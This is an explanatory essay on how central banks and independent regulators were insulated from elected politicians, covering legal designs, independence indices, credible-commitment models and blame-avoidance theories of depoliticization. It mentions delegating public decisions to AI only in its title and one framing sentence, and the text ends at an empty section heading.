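# Delegation to central banks and independent regulators as depoliticization, and what it shows about delegating decisions to AI

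## How central banks and regulators were made independent

Under central bank independence, appointed officials rather than the government of the day set a country's interest rates. Many democracies adopted it from the 1980s on. Over roughly the same period, they handed much of the oversight of telephone, energy, water and financial companies to similarly independent regulators. Political scientists call this depoliticization, which means moving a decision out of the reach of elected politicians or presenting it as no longer a political choice. A government can do one without the other. For example, a finance minister who keeps full control of interest rates may still describe every change as a technical necessity. This history is also relevant to whether governments should hand public decisions to AI systems, because it is a long and well-documented case of democracies deliberately giving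 up decisions.

A central bank issues a country's money by lending to commercial banks or buying safe assets in financial markets; households and ordinary companies hold no accounts there (van 't Klooster 2025, *Central Banks*). Most of the money people spend comes from commercial banks, which create a new deposit each time they grant a loan. The central bank influences that lending mainly through short-term interest rates. When it raises rates, banks pay more for funds and charge more for mortgages and business loans. People then borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly, but some people may lose their jobs. Cutting rates has the opposite effects.

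A regulator writes legally binding rules for firms, grants the licences they need to trade, caps prices in some industries, and fines those who break the rules. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, acts under more than 80 statutes and has collected billions of dollars in civil penalties, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An independent agency is a central bank or regulator that holds legal powers but takes no day-to-day instruction from elected politicians.

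### The terms of the delegation

Economists describe such arrangements as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may know more than the principal or want something different. Principals usually protect themselves by keeping the power to instruct and dismiss the agent. A legislature that creates an independent agency deliberately gives up much of that power. It has to rely instead on the agency's mandate (its objective and powers) and the rules on appointment, tenure and funding that it wrote into law at the start.

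Mandates differ in how much they leave the institution to decide. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, separated goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, sets its inflation target, and the Bank sets the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Van 't Klooster notes that it is the only major central bank that receives its target this way.

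Congress told the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but gave no guidance on what to do when these goals conflict. The Fed decided that stable prices meant inflation of 2 percent a year. Most central banks set their own numerical target, so a bank whose goal is fixed in law may still decide part of that goal.

Under a for-cause removal rule, an official can be dismissed only for a good reason, such as misconduct, and not over policy. The FTC's founding statute listed the acceptable reasons as inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office. The Federal Reserve Act contains only the words "for cause", which leaves courts to decide how serious the cause must be. Without such a rule, a fixed term offers little protection, since a politician could dismiss an official over an unwelcome vote.

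These protections are in tension with accountability. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an agency and a parliament, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A governor who publishes minutes and testifies before a parliamentary committee meets the first two conditions. The third is more difficult to meet, because long terms and for-cause removal exist to stop politicians from dismissing a governor over policy disagreements, the consequence they would otherwise impose.

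### Four bodies compared

Independent central banks and regulators have quite different legal designs. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes the American one at length. The rules for the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, are in the EU treaties, and the OECD's *Central banks' governance and operations* compares them with those of eleven other central banks. The Bank of England operates under a 1998 Act. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, licenses gas and electricity companies and caps many of their charges under the Utilities Act 2000.

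| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank | Bank of England | Ofgem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Congress, in general terms; the Fed picks the inflation number | EU treaty names price stability; the ECB picks the number | Parliament names price stability; the Treasury picks the number | Parliament: protect present and future energy consumers |
| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | European Council (national leaders), by qualified majority | Crown, on ministers' advice, for the governor; finance minister for four outside members of the rate committee | The minister responsible for energy |
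| Length of term | 14 years, staggered; 4 years as chair | 8 years, not renewable | 8 years for the governor, not renewable; 3 years for outside members | Up to 5 years |
| Grounds for removal | "Cause" | Serious misconduct or inability to do the job; the EU's Court of Justice decides | Long absence, bankruptcy, or unfitness for the post | Incapacity or misbehaviour |
| Budget | Outside congressional control | Own income; capital from national central banks | Own income, including a levy on banks | Licence fees from energy companies, with spending limits from Parliament |
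| Who can override | No elected official, decision by decision; Congress can change the statute | No government; changing the treaty takes every member state | Treasury, in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval | Firms can appeal to the competition authority; Parliament can legislate |

Appointment rules provide some of the protection. The Fed's board has seven governors on staggered 14-year terms. One seat expires every two years, so a president who serves four years ordinarily fills only two, though early resignations usually add more. The Fed's rate-setting committee also includes representatives of twelve regional banks, and the ECB's includes the governors of the euro countries' national central banks, so neither a US president nor the European Council picks a whole committee.

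The ECB is the hardest of the four to bring back under political control. As the economist Alan Blinder points out in *Financial Citizenship*, a legislature can revoke independence that rests on an ordinary statute just as it can revise any other law. Congress could delete the "for cause" limit on removing Federal Reserve governors, one of several options the Congressional Research Service lists in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Van 't Klooster counts at least 78 national constitutions that mention the central bank, but most countries leave the details to a central bank law. Ofgem is the closest to ministers, because one minister makes the appointments and the terms are short enough for a government that lasts a full parliament to replace most of the board.

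### How the model spread

The United States experimented first with independent central banks and regulators. Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and a second in 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the directors of both, and the second lost its charter after President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. Congress created the first independent commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate railway rates. It created the Fed in 1913 and the FTC in 1914, then restructured the Fed in 1933 and again in 1935, when it removed the Treasury secretary from the board. Also in 1935, the Supreme Court upheld the limits on a president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. That precedent protected American commissions until June 2026, when the Court overruled it in *Slaughter* but upheld the Fed's protection in *Cook*.

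Before the 1980s, according to *Financial Citizenship*, only the United States, Germany and Switzerland had anything resembling an independent central bank. Elsewhere, the central bank was normally part of the state's financial machinery, supplying banks with cash and financing government debt.

Central banks gained independence quickly after that. New Zealand passed its Reserve Bank Act in 1989, Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and Japan's government gave up direct control of the Bank of Japan the same year. Countries that wanted to join the euro had to make their national central banks independent first. Romelli (2022), in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, tracked the central bank laws of 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and found 2,490 changes, of which 286 altered the degree of independence. The busiest year was 1998, when the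 ECB was established.

Some governments made their central banks more independent partly because of outside influence. In Romelli's data, countries were more likely to strengthen independence after high inflation, after taking a loan from the International Monetary Fund, when joining a currency union, and when their neighbours' central banks were already more independent. A single statute could also change the rules for several countries at once. In 2010 the Central Bank of West African States, which several low-income countries share, rose from 0.36 to 0.81 on Romelli's independence scale of 0 to 1.

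Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, extended the count to 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found 370 reforms, of which 279 raised independence and 91 lowered it. The average independence score rose from 0.461 in the 1980s to 0.507 in the 1990s, 0.606 in the 2000s and 0.672 in 2018–2023. Reform slowed between 2010 and 2015, after the financial crisis, then picked up again, with 35 reforms raising independence and 7 lowering it from 2016 on. However, the sample grew from 110 countries in the 1980s to 149 in the 1990s, and most former communist states enter the data only with the laws they wrote after communism. Some of the rise in the average may therefore come from countries joining the sample rather than from existing central banks gaining independence.

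For most of the twentieth century, European states owned their telephone, gas, electricity and water companies, so they had little use for separate bodies to regulate them. Privatization created a need for regulators, because a private owner of the only telephone network or water main could otherwise charge what it liked. Britain set up a telecommunications regulator, Oftel, in 1984 when it sold British Telecom, a gas regulator in 1986, and regulators for water and electricity in 1989. European law then spread the design. A 1990 directive made member states separate the regulation of telecommunications from the companies that ran the networks, which mattered because many governments still owned those companies. Directives of 2009 went further for energy and barred national regulators from taking instructions from any government.

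### What an independence index scores

Romelli's numbers come from reading statutes. A coder takes a country's central bank law and answers 42 questions about it: who appoints the governor and for how long, whether the bank may lend to the government and on what terms, who approves its budget, and so on. Each answer earns a mark from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The questions fall into six groups, which cover the governor and board, monetary policy and conflicts with the government, objectives, lending to the government, the bank's own finances, and reporting. The index is the average of the six group averages:

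$$\text{Index} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{g=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}s_{gi}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of questions in group $g$ and $s_{gi}$ is the mark for question $i$ in that group.

The index gives its six groups of questions equal weight, so a question counts for more when its group has fewer questions. The group on the governor and board has 14 questions, and the group on objectives has one. Moving from the lowest mark to the highest on objectives adds 1/6 (about 0.17) to a law's score, while the same change on dismissal of the governor adds 1/84 (about 0.012). The mark for objectives depends on the priority the law gives to price stability, and it rose the most of any group, more than doubling between 1950 and 2023. Part of the measured growth in independence is therefore a narrowing of the central bank's job.

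After 2008, many governments gave their central banks a larger role in supervising commercial banks, which could lower the banks' scores on the index even though it increased their power. The index treats that role as a reduction in independence, on the reasoning that it can conflict with price stability and draw the central bank into politics.

The two older standard indices, by Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini (1991) and Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), use 15 and 16 criteria and share only nine. Romelli recalculated both for the longer period, and both rise from the late 1980s much as the newer index does. The worldwide trend therefore looks solid, although a country's score depends a good deal on the index used.

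All three measure legal independence, the insulation written into statute. Actual independence, the insulation an agency has in practice, can differ from it in either direction. In the OECD's comparison, the executive alone appoints and can dismiss the governor in both Switzerland and Turkey, with a term of six years in Switzerland and five in Turkey. Yet Turkey's president removed three governors between 2019 and 2021, while Switzerland has one of the oldest traditions of central bank independence. Practice can also change without a change in the law. From 1942 the Fed held down interest rates on US government debt to help the Treasury pay for the war. It stopped in 1951 after an agreement with the Treasury, and Congress passed no new law.

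Researchers who want to measure independence in practice often count how frequently a country replaces its central bank governor, on the theory that rapid turnover means politicians are removing governors who displease them. Romelli points out that the count ignores why each governor left and overlooks the rest of the board. The count can also mislead because a governor who always obliges the finance minister may stay for decades, and the long tenure would then register as independence. Romelli uses only statutes because nobody has found a way to compare political pressure across so many countries and years. The gap between law and practice is probably widest in developing countries, where officials often work around the law, and these include many of the countries whose scores have risen fastest.

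## The case from credible commitment

Economists usually defend central bank independence as a way to make promises of low inflation believable. A government that controls interest rates can break such a promise, and firms and unions take this into account when they set prices and wages. The government gives up that power by handing control of rates to officials it cannot instruct or easily dismiss. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when people believe it because the promiser has given up the power, or the incentive, to break it.

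### Why a well-meaning government would break its promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that wants exactly what its citizens want and knows how its decisions affect the economy. They found that even this government does worse by picking the best available policy at each moment than by following a suitable rule, because people's decisions today depend on what they expect it to do tomorrow. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best to carry out once people have relied on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

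One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to build. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams there, and if people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once a town stands on the plain, protecting it is worth the money. People who foresee this build their houses, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent both. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would get fewer inventions.

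According to Kydland and Prescott, the problem arises because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how expectations of tomorrow's decision affect what people do today. It arises even if each policymaker in the model weighs the whole future carefully. It also doesn't depend on greed or on conflict between social groups. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it occurs even in a society of identical households.

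Governments face this kind of temptation with inflation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon 1983) describes two gains from unexpected inflation. The first is that output and employment rise, because workers and firms agreed wages expecting prices to rise more slowly, so labour becomes cheaper in real terms. Even a government with no interest in votes may want this, since taxes and unemployment benefits can hold employment below the best level for society. The second is that unexpected inflation shrinks the real value of the government's debts. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one extra percentage point of surprise inflation cut the real value of its debt by about $10 billion, roughly what it earned in a year from the Fed's creation of money. Both gains disappear if people expect the inflation, because they then ask for higher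 wages and interest rates.

### From temptation to inflation bias

Two equations are enough to show what follows. The first describes output:

$$y = y_n + (\pi - \pi^e) + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is output, $y_n$ is its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation, and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is a shock such as a bad harvest. Output rises above normal only if inflation turns out higher than people expected or the economy has a stroke of luck. The second equation gives the cost to society:

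$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(y - y_n - k)^2$$

Society dislikes inflation and would like output to be $k$ above its normal level. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation. The model treats zero as the best rate of inflation, but if society preferred 2 percent, $\pi$ would measure the distance from 2 percent. The economist Bennett McCallum used an objective of this form in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (1996). Barro and Gordon's version is slightly simpler, because the benefit of surprise inflation rises linearly with its size.

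Suppose there is no shock. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\pi - \pi^e - k)^2$$

The policymaker chooses $\pi$ after people have formed their expectations, and so takes $\pi^e$ as fixed. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to $\pi$ is zero, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}(\pi^e + k)$$

People who understand the policymaker's position can work this out too, so they expect exactly the inflation they will get. Setting $\pi^e = \pi$ and solving leaves

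$$\pi = \lambda k$$

The inflation bias is the above-zero inflation that results whenever society wants output above its normal level, $y_n$. Output still stays at $y_n$ because people expect the inflation.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k = 6$, if the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps its promise, output is normal and the cost is $0.25 \times 6^2 = 9$. But once people have agreed their wages, the government does best by breaking the promise and choosing 2 percent inflation, which raises output by 2 and lowers the cost to 6. People who foresee this will not believe the promise, and expected inflation rises until the government no longer gains by exceeding it. That happens at 3 percent, where the cost is 13.5. Everyone is worse off than if the government had been unable to break its promise.

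A government might keep its word to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon modelled this by assuming that after a broken promise people expect the higher inflation rate for one period and then trust the government again. In the example, breaking the promise reduces the government's losses by 3 now (from 9 to 6) and increases them by 4.5 in the next period (from 9 to 13.5). The government therefore keeps its promise only if it weighs next period's losses at least two-thirds as heavily as today's, and a government that expects to lose an election may well give them less weight. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the gain now and the added loss later are equal, so a government that discounts the future at all cannot sustain zero inflation by reputation alone. It can sustain only a rate between zero and the full bias.

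### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) suggested that society could instead appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Suppose the banker's weight on output is 0.1 where society's is 0.5. The banker still wants output to be 6 above normal, but is less willing to accept inflation to get it, and people know this. Inflation falls from 3 percent to 0.6 percent, and the loss, measured by society's weights, falls from 13.5 to 9.18.

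The drawback of this arrangement is that output falls further when a bad shock hits. People fix their wages before the shock, but the policymaker can respond after seeing it, so a little extra inflation can cushion the fall in output. With a banker who places weight $\lambda$ on output, output moves by $\varepsilon/(1+\lambda)$. After a shock of −3, a banker who shared society's weights would let inflation rise by 1 percentage point, and output would fall by 2. The conservative banker lets inflation rise by only about 0.27 points, and output falls by 2.73. Society therefore should not choose a banker who cares only about inflation. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on it.

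In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff calls this trade-off between credibility and flexibility the central conclusion of the earlier paper, and argues that central banks later forgot it. Many economists came to believe that a well-chosen rule would remove the trade-off. In Rogoff's view, central banks then stuck too rigidly to their inflation targets in 2008, which made the recession deeper and longer. One remedy is an escape clause. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes economist Susanne Lohmann's version, in which the government may overrule the conservative banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. The Treasury's power to override the Bank of England is an escape clause of this kind.

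A banker chosen for disagreeing with the public will also tend to be unpopular. The economist Carola Binder says in the Mercatus Center's *Carola Binder on Political Pressure and the Twin Deficits of Central Banking* that central banks are unpopular by design under Rogoff's theory.

### Performance contracts and New Zealand's 1989 Act

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed how to avoid the trade-off in theory. The government appoints a banker who shares society's weights and signs a contract that ties the banker's reward to inflation. In the example above, the right contract would penalize the banker by 3 (the value of $\lambda k$) for every percentage point of inflation. This exactly cancels the temptation to create surprise inflation, so people expect zero inflation. Because the penalty per point is constant, it does not change how strongly the banker responds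 to a shock, and output again falls by 2 rather than 2.73.

The table compares the arrangements using the same numbers. The last column assumes shocks that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Cost to society without shocks | Change in output after a shock of −3 | Average cost with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with society's weights | 3% | 13.5 | −2 | 15 |
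| Conservative banker, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.6% | 9.18 | −2.73 | 11.08 |
| Banker who ignores output, $\lambda = 0$ | 0% | 9 | −3 | 11.25 |
| Society's weights plus Walsh's contract | 0% | 9 | −2 | 10.5 |

The contract does best, but its simple form works only if the banker shares society's preferences; otherwise it has to be more complicated. Governments have also been slow to fine their central bankers. Walsh showed that a rule to dismiss a governor when inflation passes a certain level could have the same effect as the penalty. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a suitable inflation target could also remove the bias, though inflation would vary too much. Svensson thought targets much easier to put into practice than contracts.

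New Zealand came closest to adopting such a contract. Its Reserve Bank Act took effect in February 1990, before the theory existed, with the support of both main parties. Walsh compared the Act with the theory in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995). The 1964 law that the Act replaced had required the bank to promote growth, trade, full employment, social welfare and stable prices. The Act made stable prices the bank's primary function. It also required the finance minister and the governor to agree on a specific target and publish it, and they settled on consumer price inflation of 0 to 2 percent.

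The agreement excused a missed target if the cause was a swing in import or export prices, a change in indirect taxes or government levies, a natural disaster, or livestock disease. All of these raise prices by disrupting supply, and the central bank causes none of them. Within these terms, the governor could set policy freely. Unlike in the United States, where a committee decides, the Act made the governor personally responsible for the result, and the government could dismiss a governor who missed the target. The government could also change the target, but only in public.

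Early evidence on whether the Act made low inflation more believable was mixed. Surveys showed that New Zealanders lowered their expectations only after inflation had fallen, and one statistical test found no credibility before mid-1992, when inflation had been within the target band for more than six months. This suggests that the bank gained its credibility by lowering inflation and got little from the Act itself. However, Walsh cites a study in which the public's forecasts moved closer to the bank's after the Act. Inflation then fell faster than both the public and the bank had forecast, which could make the public look more sceptical than it was.

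By 1995 the bank expected consumer price inflation to exceed 3 percent, but it argued that "underlying" inflation, which leaves out certain price changes, would peak at 1.9 percent and so stay within the band. Walsh took this as a sign that a central bank can get around even a carefully written contract if it helps define the measure of success.

Walsh also had a more general reason for keeping the government involved in setting targets. A conservative banker who could choose the central bank's objective would pick someone still more conservative, as society did in Rogoff's model. That person would do the same, until nobody in charge cared about unemployment. This would happen however much the public cared about it. The argument supports giving central banks instrument independence but not goal independence, and it counts against letting the ECB set its own inflation target.

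### Regulators and sunk investment

Owners of power lines, water mains and telephone networks face the same problem as people who agree wages in advance. The owners have to spend most of the money before they earn any revenue, and they cannot move the assets afterwards.

Suppose a power line costs £100 million to build and £2 million a year to run, and investors need another £8 million a year to recover their money with a normal return. Before construction, the government would promise prices that bring in £10 million a year, because otherwise nobody would build the line. Once the line is built, the owner will keep it running for anything above £2 million a year. The government can then cut bills for millions of voters at the expense of a few shareholders, without interrupting the electricity supply. Investors who foresee this will demand a higher return to cover the risk, or not build at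 all. As with the 3 percent inflation in the earlier example, customers are worse off because the government cannot bind itself, even if it never cuts the price.

Reputation is probably weaker protection here than in monetary policy. People revise their wage demands every year or so, so they can quickly punish a government for unexpected inflation. But a network may last for decades, so a government that has just acquired a new network may not need investors again until long after the ministers who cut the price have retired.

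An independent regulator can help by taking the decision on prices away from ministers. But its mandate must also give investors some protection, because a regulator whose only duty was to lower bills would have the same reason as a minister to cut prices once the line was built. Ofgem's duty to future consumers protects investors indirectly, since those consumers need somebody to keep building networks, and the companies' right of appeal adds to that protection. Long-term contracts enforced by courts could provide some of the same protection without a regulator, but nobody writing a thirty-year contract can foresee every change in costs and technology.

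This part of the argument applies mainly to regulators that set prices for companies with large fixed assets. It applies much less to a body such as the FTC when it pursues firms for deceiving their customers, since no investor has sunk money because of a promise that the government might later want to break.

### Agents and trustees

Delegating for credibility changes what a government should want from the people it appoints, as the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). Governments often delegate to save time or to use expertise they lack, and then they want an agent who shares their aims and follows instructions. A government that delegates to make a promise credible needs what Majone calls a trustee, someone who takes over the decision itself and will refuse the government's requests when it is tempted to break its word.

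Rogoff's conservative banker is a trustee in this sense. Society gains because the banker's preferences differ from its own, and it would lose that gain if it could make the banker follow its preferences. Central bank laws therefore restrict the usual ways of controlling an agent. Walsh's banker is closer to an ordinary agent with unusually good incentives. New Zealand's Act combined the two approaches by barring ministers from interfering in the governor's decisions but letting them dismiss a governor who performed poorly.

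Majone thought democracies particularly need trustees, because elected governments hold office for a limited time and their successors can reverse their policies. Investors and wage-setters have to plan beyond the next election. The same reasoning could justify taking many decisions away from elected politicians, since most policies work better if people expect them to last. The case for delegation is strongest where people must act before the government does, where the government would then gain from acting against their expectations, and where the public broadly agrees on the goal. If voters disagree about the goal, a new government that reverses its predecessor's policy may only be doing what it was elected to do.

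### Whether delegation only moves the problem

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive for breaking promises but "merely relocate it". In the numerical example, after the central bank has persuaded people to expect zero inflation, the government can still reduce its loss from 9 to 6 by overruling the bank. If the penalty for overruling it, in lost votes or nervous financial markets, is less than 3, the government will do so, and people will expect it to. If the government can increase that penalty, it could presumably attach the same penalty to breaking the promise itself and manage without an independent bank.

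When Rogoff tried to publish the 1985 paper, referees raised a similar objection, that an independent central bank was only a "superficial veil" that the government could remove whenever convenient. Rogoff answers that creating the bank puts practical obstacles in the government's way, and that these may be enough. Walsh makes the same reply in more detail, arguing that an institution is generally harder to change than a policy because the government may need a new law or a larger majority than usual, and has to explain itself in public. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, likewise argue that political institutions can slow an attempt to rewrite the terms of delegation, reduce what the government gains from it, or prevent it.

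Formal models have not settled how far such obstacles help. In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Jensen (1997) found that delegation does not overcome the credibility problem if the government can replace the central banker freely. If the government suffers a loss from replacing the banker, results improve, but the best policy becomes less credible. Driffill and Rotondi also assumed such a loss in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, but reached the more favourable conclusion that delegation allows some economies to sustain zero inflation when they otherwise could not.

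In *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, Perino (2008) replies to McCallum but accepts his premise. Perino considers a government that promises to pay a firm for completing a project, such as a major construction job. Once the work is done, the government would rather not pay. It can write the promise into law at a certain cost and would face the same cost again to undo it, so the firm believes the promise only if breaking it would cost more than paying. The government can also use the same legal procedures to protect an official who decides the payment instead. Perino finds that if everyone knows the right payment in advance, McCallum is correct and the official adds nothing.

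The answer changes if the project's value is uncertain. A fixed promise then forces the government to pay in full even for a project of little value, and no law can list every possible case in advance. An official can reduce the payment when the project is worth less, without being tempted to refuse payment just because the work is finished. Each unit of commitment is therefore worth more to the government, so it chooses more commitment. For monetary policy, this suggests that a government should prefer an independent central bank to a fixed rule, such as Milton Friedman's for the growth of money, if it cannot foresee shocks but can find officials who respond to them sensibly.

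McCallum's objection still applies where delegation is easy to reverse. A government does not bind itself merely by declaring its central bank independent, as the dismissals of governors in Turkey showed. The commitment is much firmer in the euro area, where it rests on a treaty. Perino also mentions research suggesting that delegation works better when several parties with different interests can each block a change. On this view, a central bank gets much of its credibility from the rest of the political system.

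### Whether central bankers feel the temptation

The other main objection concerns $k$, the extra output that policymakers are supposed to want. Drawing on experience at the Federal Reserve Board, Blinder (1997), in *What Central Bankers Could Learn from Academics*, argues that real central bankers are not tempted to push output above its normal level by surprising people with inflation. If that is right, $k$ is zero for the people who set interest rates, and so is the bias $\lambda k$. They would need neither an unusual dislike of inflation nor a contract to keep it down.

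McCallum agrees that central banks need not produce an inflation bias, but thinks Blinder's premise is unrealistic. In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, he criticizes a paper by Mervyn King of the Bank of England for making the same assumption. McCallum argues that the Fed's officials would surely have preferred unemployment of 4 to 4.5 percent to the 5.5 to 6 percent they had, if they could have had it without inflation. In his view, they hold back because they understand that people will not be fooled on average, so trying would be futile. But in the model, the temptation arises precisely when people do believe the promise. Officials who hold back then must value the future highly. A long term of office makes that easier, which is an argument for independence.

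Blinder's observation weakens the case for delegation less than the case for schemes to control central bankers. The argument for delegation requires that elected politicians feel the temptation, and it is stronger if the officials who replace them do not. In the example, a banker who puts the same weight on inflation as society does, but has no wish to push output above normal, would deliver zero inflation on average and let output fall by only 2 after a shock of −3. This matches the result of Walsh's contract without any penalty, so society would only need to appoint such people and leave them alone.

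It is harder to show that temptation caused the high inflation that made independence popular. McCallum compared US interest rates with those recommended by the Taylor rule, a formula that raises rates when inflation or output is above its desired level. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the formula's rates were at least 3 percentage points higher than the Fed's, and for a while in early 1980 the gap was more than 10 points. The Fed was already independent by law. McCallum's explanation is that some important central banks had not yet accepted that inflation depended on monetary policy. If they were mistaken rather than tempted, better economics might have ended the inflation without changing who made the decisions. Both the economics and the institutions changed in the following years, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to lowering inflation.

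This theory is also an odd basis for supporting powerful central banks, because Kydland and Prescott argued against discretion and most independent central banks have a good deal of it. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* criticizes economists for dwelling on inflation bias while ignoring the risks of giving central bankers as much latitude as possible. Rogoff's and Walsh's models include the harm done by a banker who cares too little about output, but they assume that society knows the banker's preferences when it makes the appointment, whereas a real government has to guess them.

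McCallum attacked the standard theory but supports independence for a simpler reason. According to *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), output and employment begin to rise within two or three months of an interest rate cut, while inflation picks up only after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore cut too often. Economists of nearly every school accept that the good effects come first, and the argument does not depend on anyone wanting to fool the public. It supports giving control of interest rates to people who will still be in office when inflation rises, but not letting them choose the goal. McCallum would have Congress pick the price index and the target, and leave the Fed the technical task of meeting it.

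## The explanation from blame and political advantage

Politicians may also delegate for their own advantage, whether or not it makes their promises more believable. A finance minister who no longer sets interest rates can tell voters whose mortgage payments go up that the central bank made the decision. A party that expects to lose the next election can protect a favoured policy from its opponents by delegating it. These motives often lead to the same reform as the wish for credibility, so it is hard to tell from the reform alone why a government chose it.

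### What a politician gains by giving up a decision

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Suppose a minister gains one point of support by cutting interest rates and loses two by raising them. After one cut and one rise, the minister is down a point, so he or she would do better to give up both decisions, provided voters then hold somebody else responsible.

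This reasoning covers decisions to which the commitment theory hardly applies. In Britain, an expert body called NICE advises on which drugs the National Health Service should pay for. Few people make plans that depend on a minister's promise about a particular cancer drug. But every refusal upsets patients and their families, so a health minister has a reason to leave refusals to experts.

The two theories also differ over which powers a government should keep. A government should make the agency difficult to overrule if it wants to be believed, but if it only wants a scapegoat, it can keep its influence as long as voters don't notice.

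### Depoliticization as a way of governing

The political economist Peter Burnham applied this idea to Britain in 2001, defining depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) treats this as the field's founding definition. In the 1960s and 1970s, British governments set limits on pay, owned major industries and tried to plan the economy, so a strike over wages easily became a dispute with ministers. Burnham argued that Tony Blair's Labour government, elected in 1997, preferred to manage the economy through rules and independent bodies. This won the confidence of financial markets and let ministers offload responsibility for unpopular results.

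On this view, ministers can hand over a decision without losing control of the outcome. The chapter *Depoliticisation economic crisis and political management* argues that placing contested decisions one step away from ministers can "paradoxically enhance political control".

Other scholars accept that British governments changed their methods but disagree about why. Burnham pointed to changes in the international financial system. In *The domestic origins of depoliticisation in the area of British economic policy*, Buller and Flinders (2005) add that conditions inside Britain had made it damaging for governments to intervene actively in industry and easier for them to step back. In *Depoliticisation, the management of money and the renewal of social democracy*, Strange doubts that Labour was committed to depoliticization at all and describes its policy as a form of Keynesianism (using government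 policy to steady demand and employment) within self-imposed constraints.

In *Depoliticisation*, Flinders and Buller (2006) distinguished three tactics. Under the institutional tactic, a government sets the broad aims and leaves day-to-day decisions to an agency, as Britain did with the Bank of England. Under the rule-based tactic, ministers still decide but commit themselves to a published rule. Britain did this when it joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in 1990 and promised to keep the pound within a set range against other European currencies, because a chancellor could then present a rise in interest rates as a requirement of membership. The third tactic, preference-shaping, is persuasion. A government might say that global competition leaves it no choice over business taxes, and if voters agree, it needs neither an agency nor a rule. Flinders and Buller stress that decisions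 stay political under all three tactics, which change only where or how they are made.

Colin Hay's book *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) defines a matter as political if people can deliberate about it and have a real collective choice. According to openDemocracy's review of the book, *Why we hate politics by Colin Hay the politics we deserve*, an issue can move out of government while remaining a public matter, then become a private one, and finally pass into the "realm of necessity", where people think nobody has a choice. Pensions could follow this route if a government gave control of them to an independent board, then told households to save for themselves, and eventually people came to see poverty in old age as a fact of life.

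Giving a central bank control of interest rates takes only the first of these steps, since newspapers and politicians can still argue about every decision. But Hay thinks thirty years of such transfers led people to disdain politicians and doubt that formal politics could achieve much. This is plausible, but scandals and slow growth may also have lowered trust, and politicians may have delegated partly because voters already distrusted them.

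People other than ministers can also move an issue in this way. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, published in *Policy & Politics*, criticizes Burnham, as well as Flinders and Buller, for concentrating on government and neglecting others, such as the media. A minister who calls a rate rise a technical matter will persuade few people if every newspaper treats it as a choice between borrowers and savers.

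### Successors, lenders and neighbours

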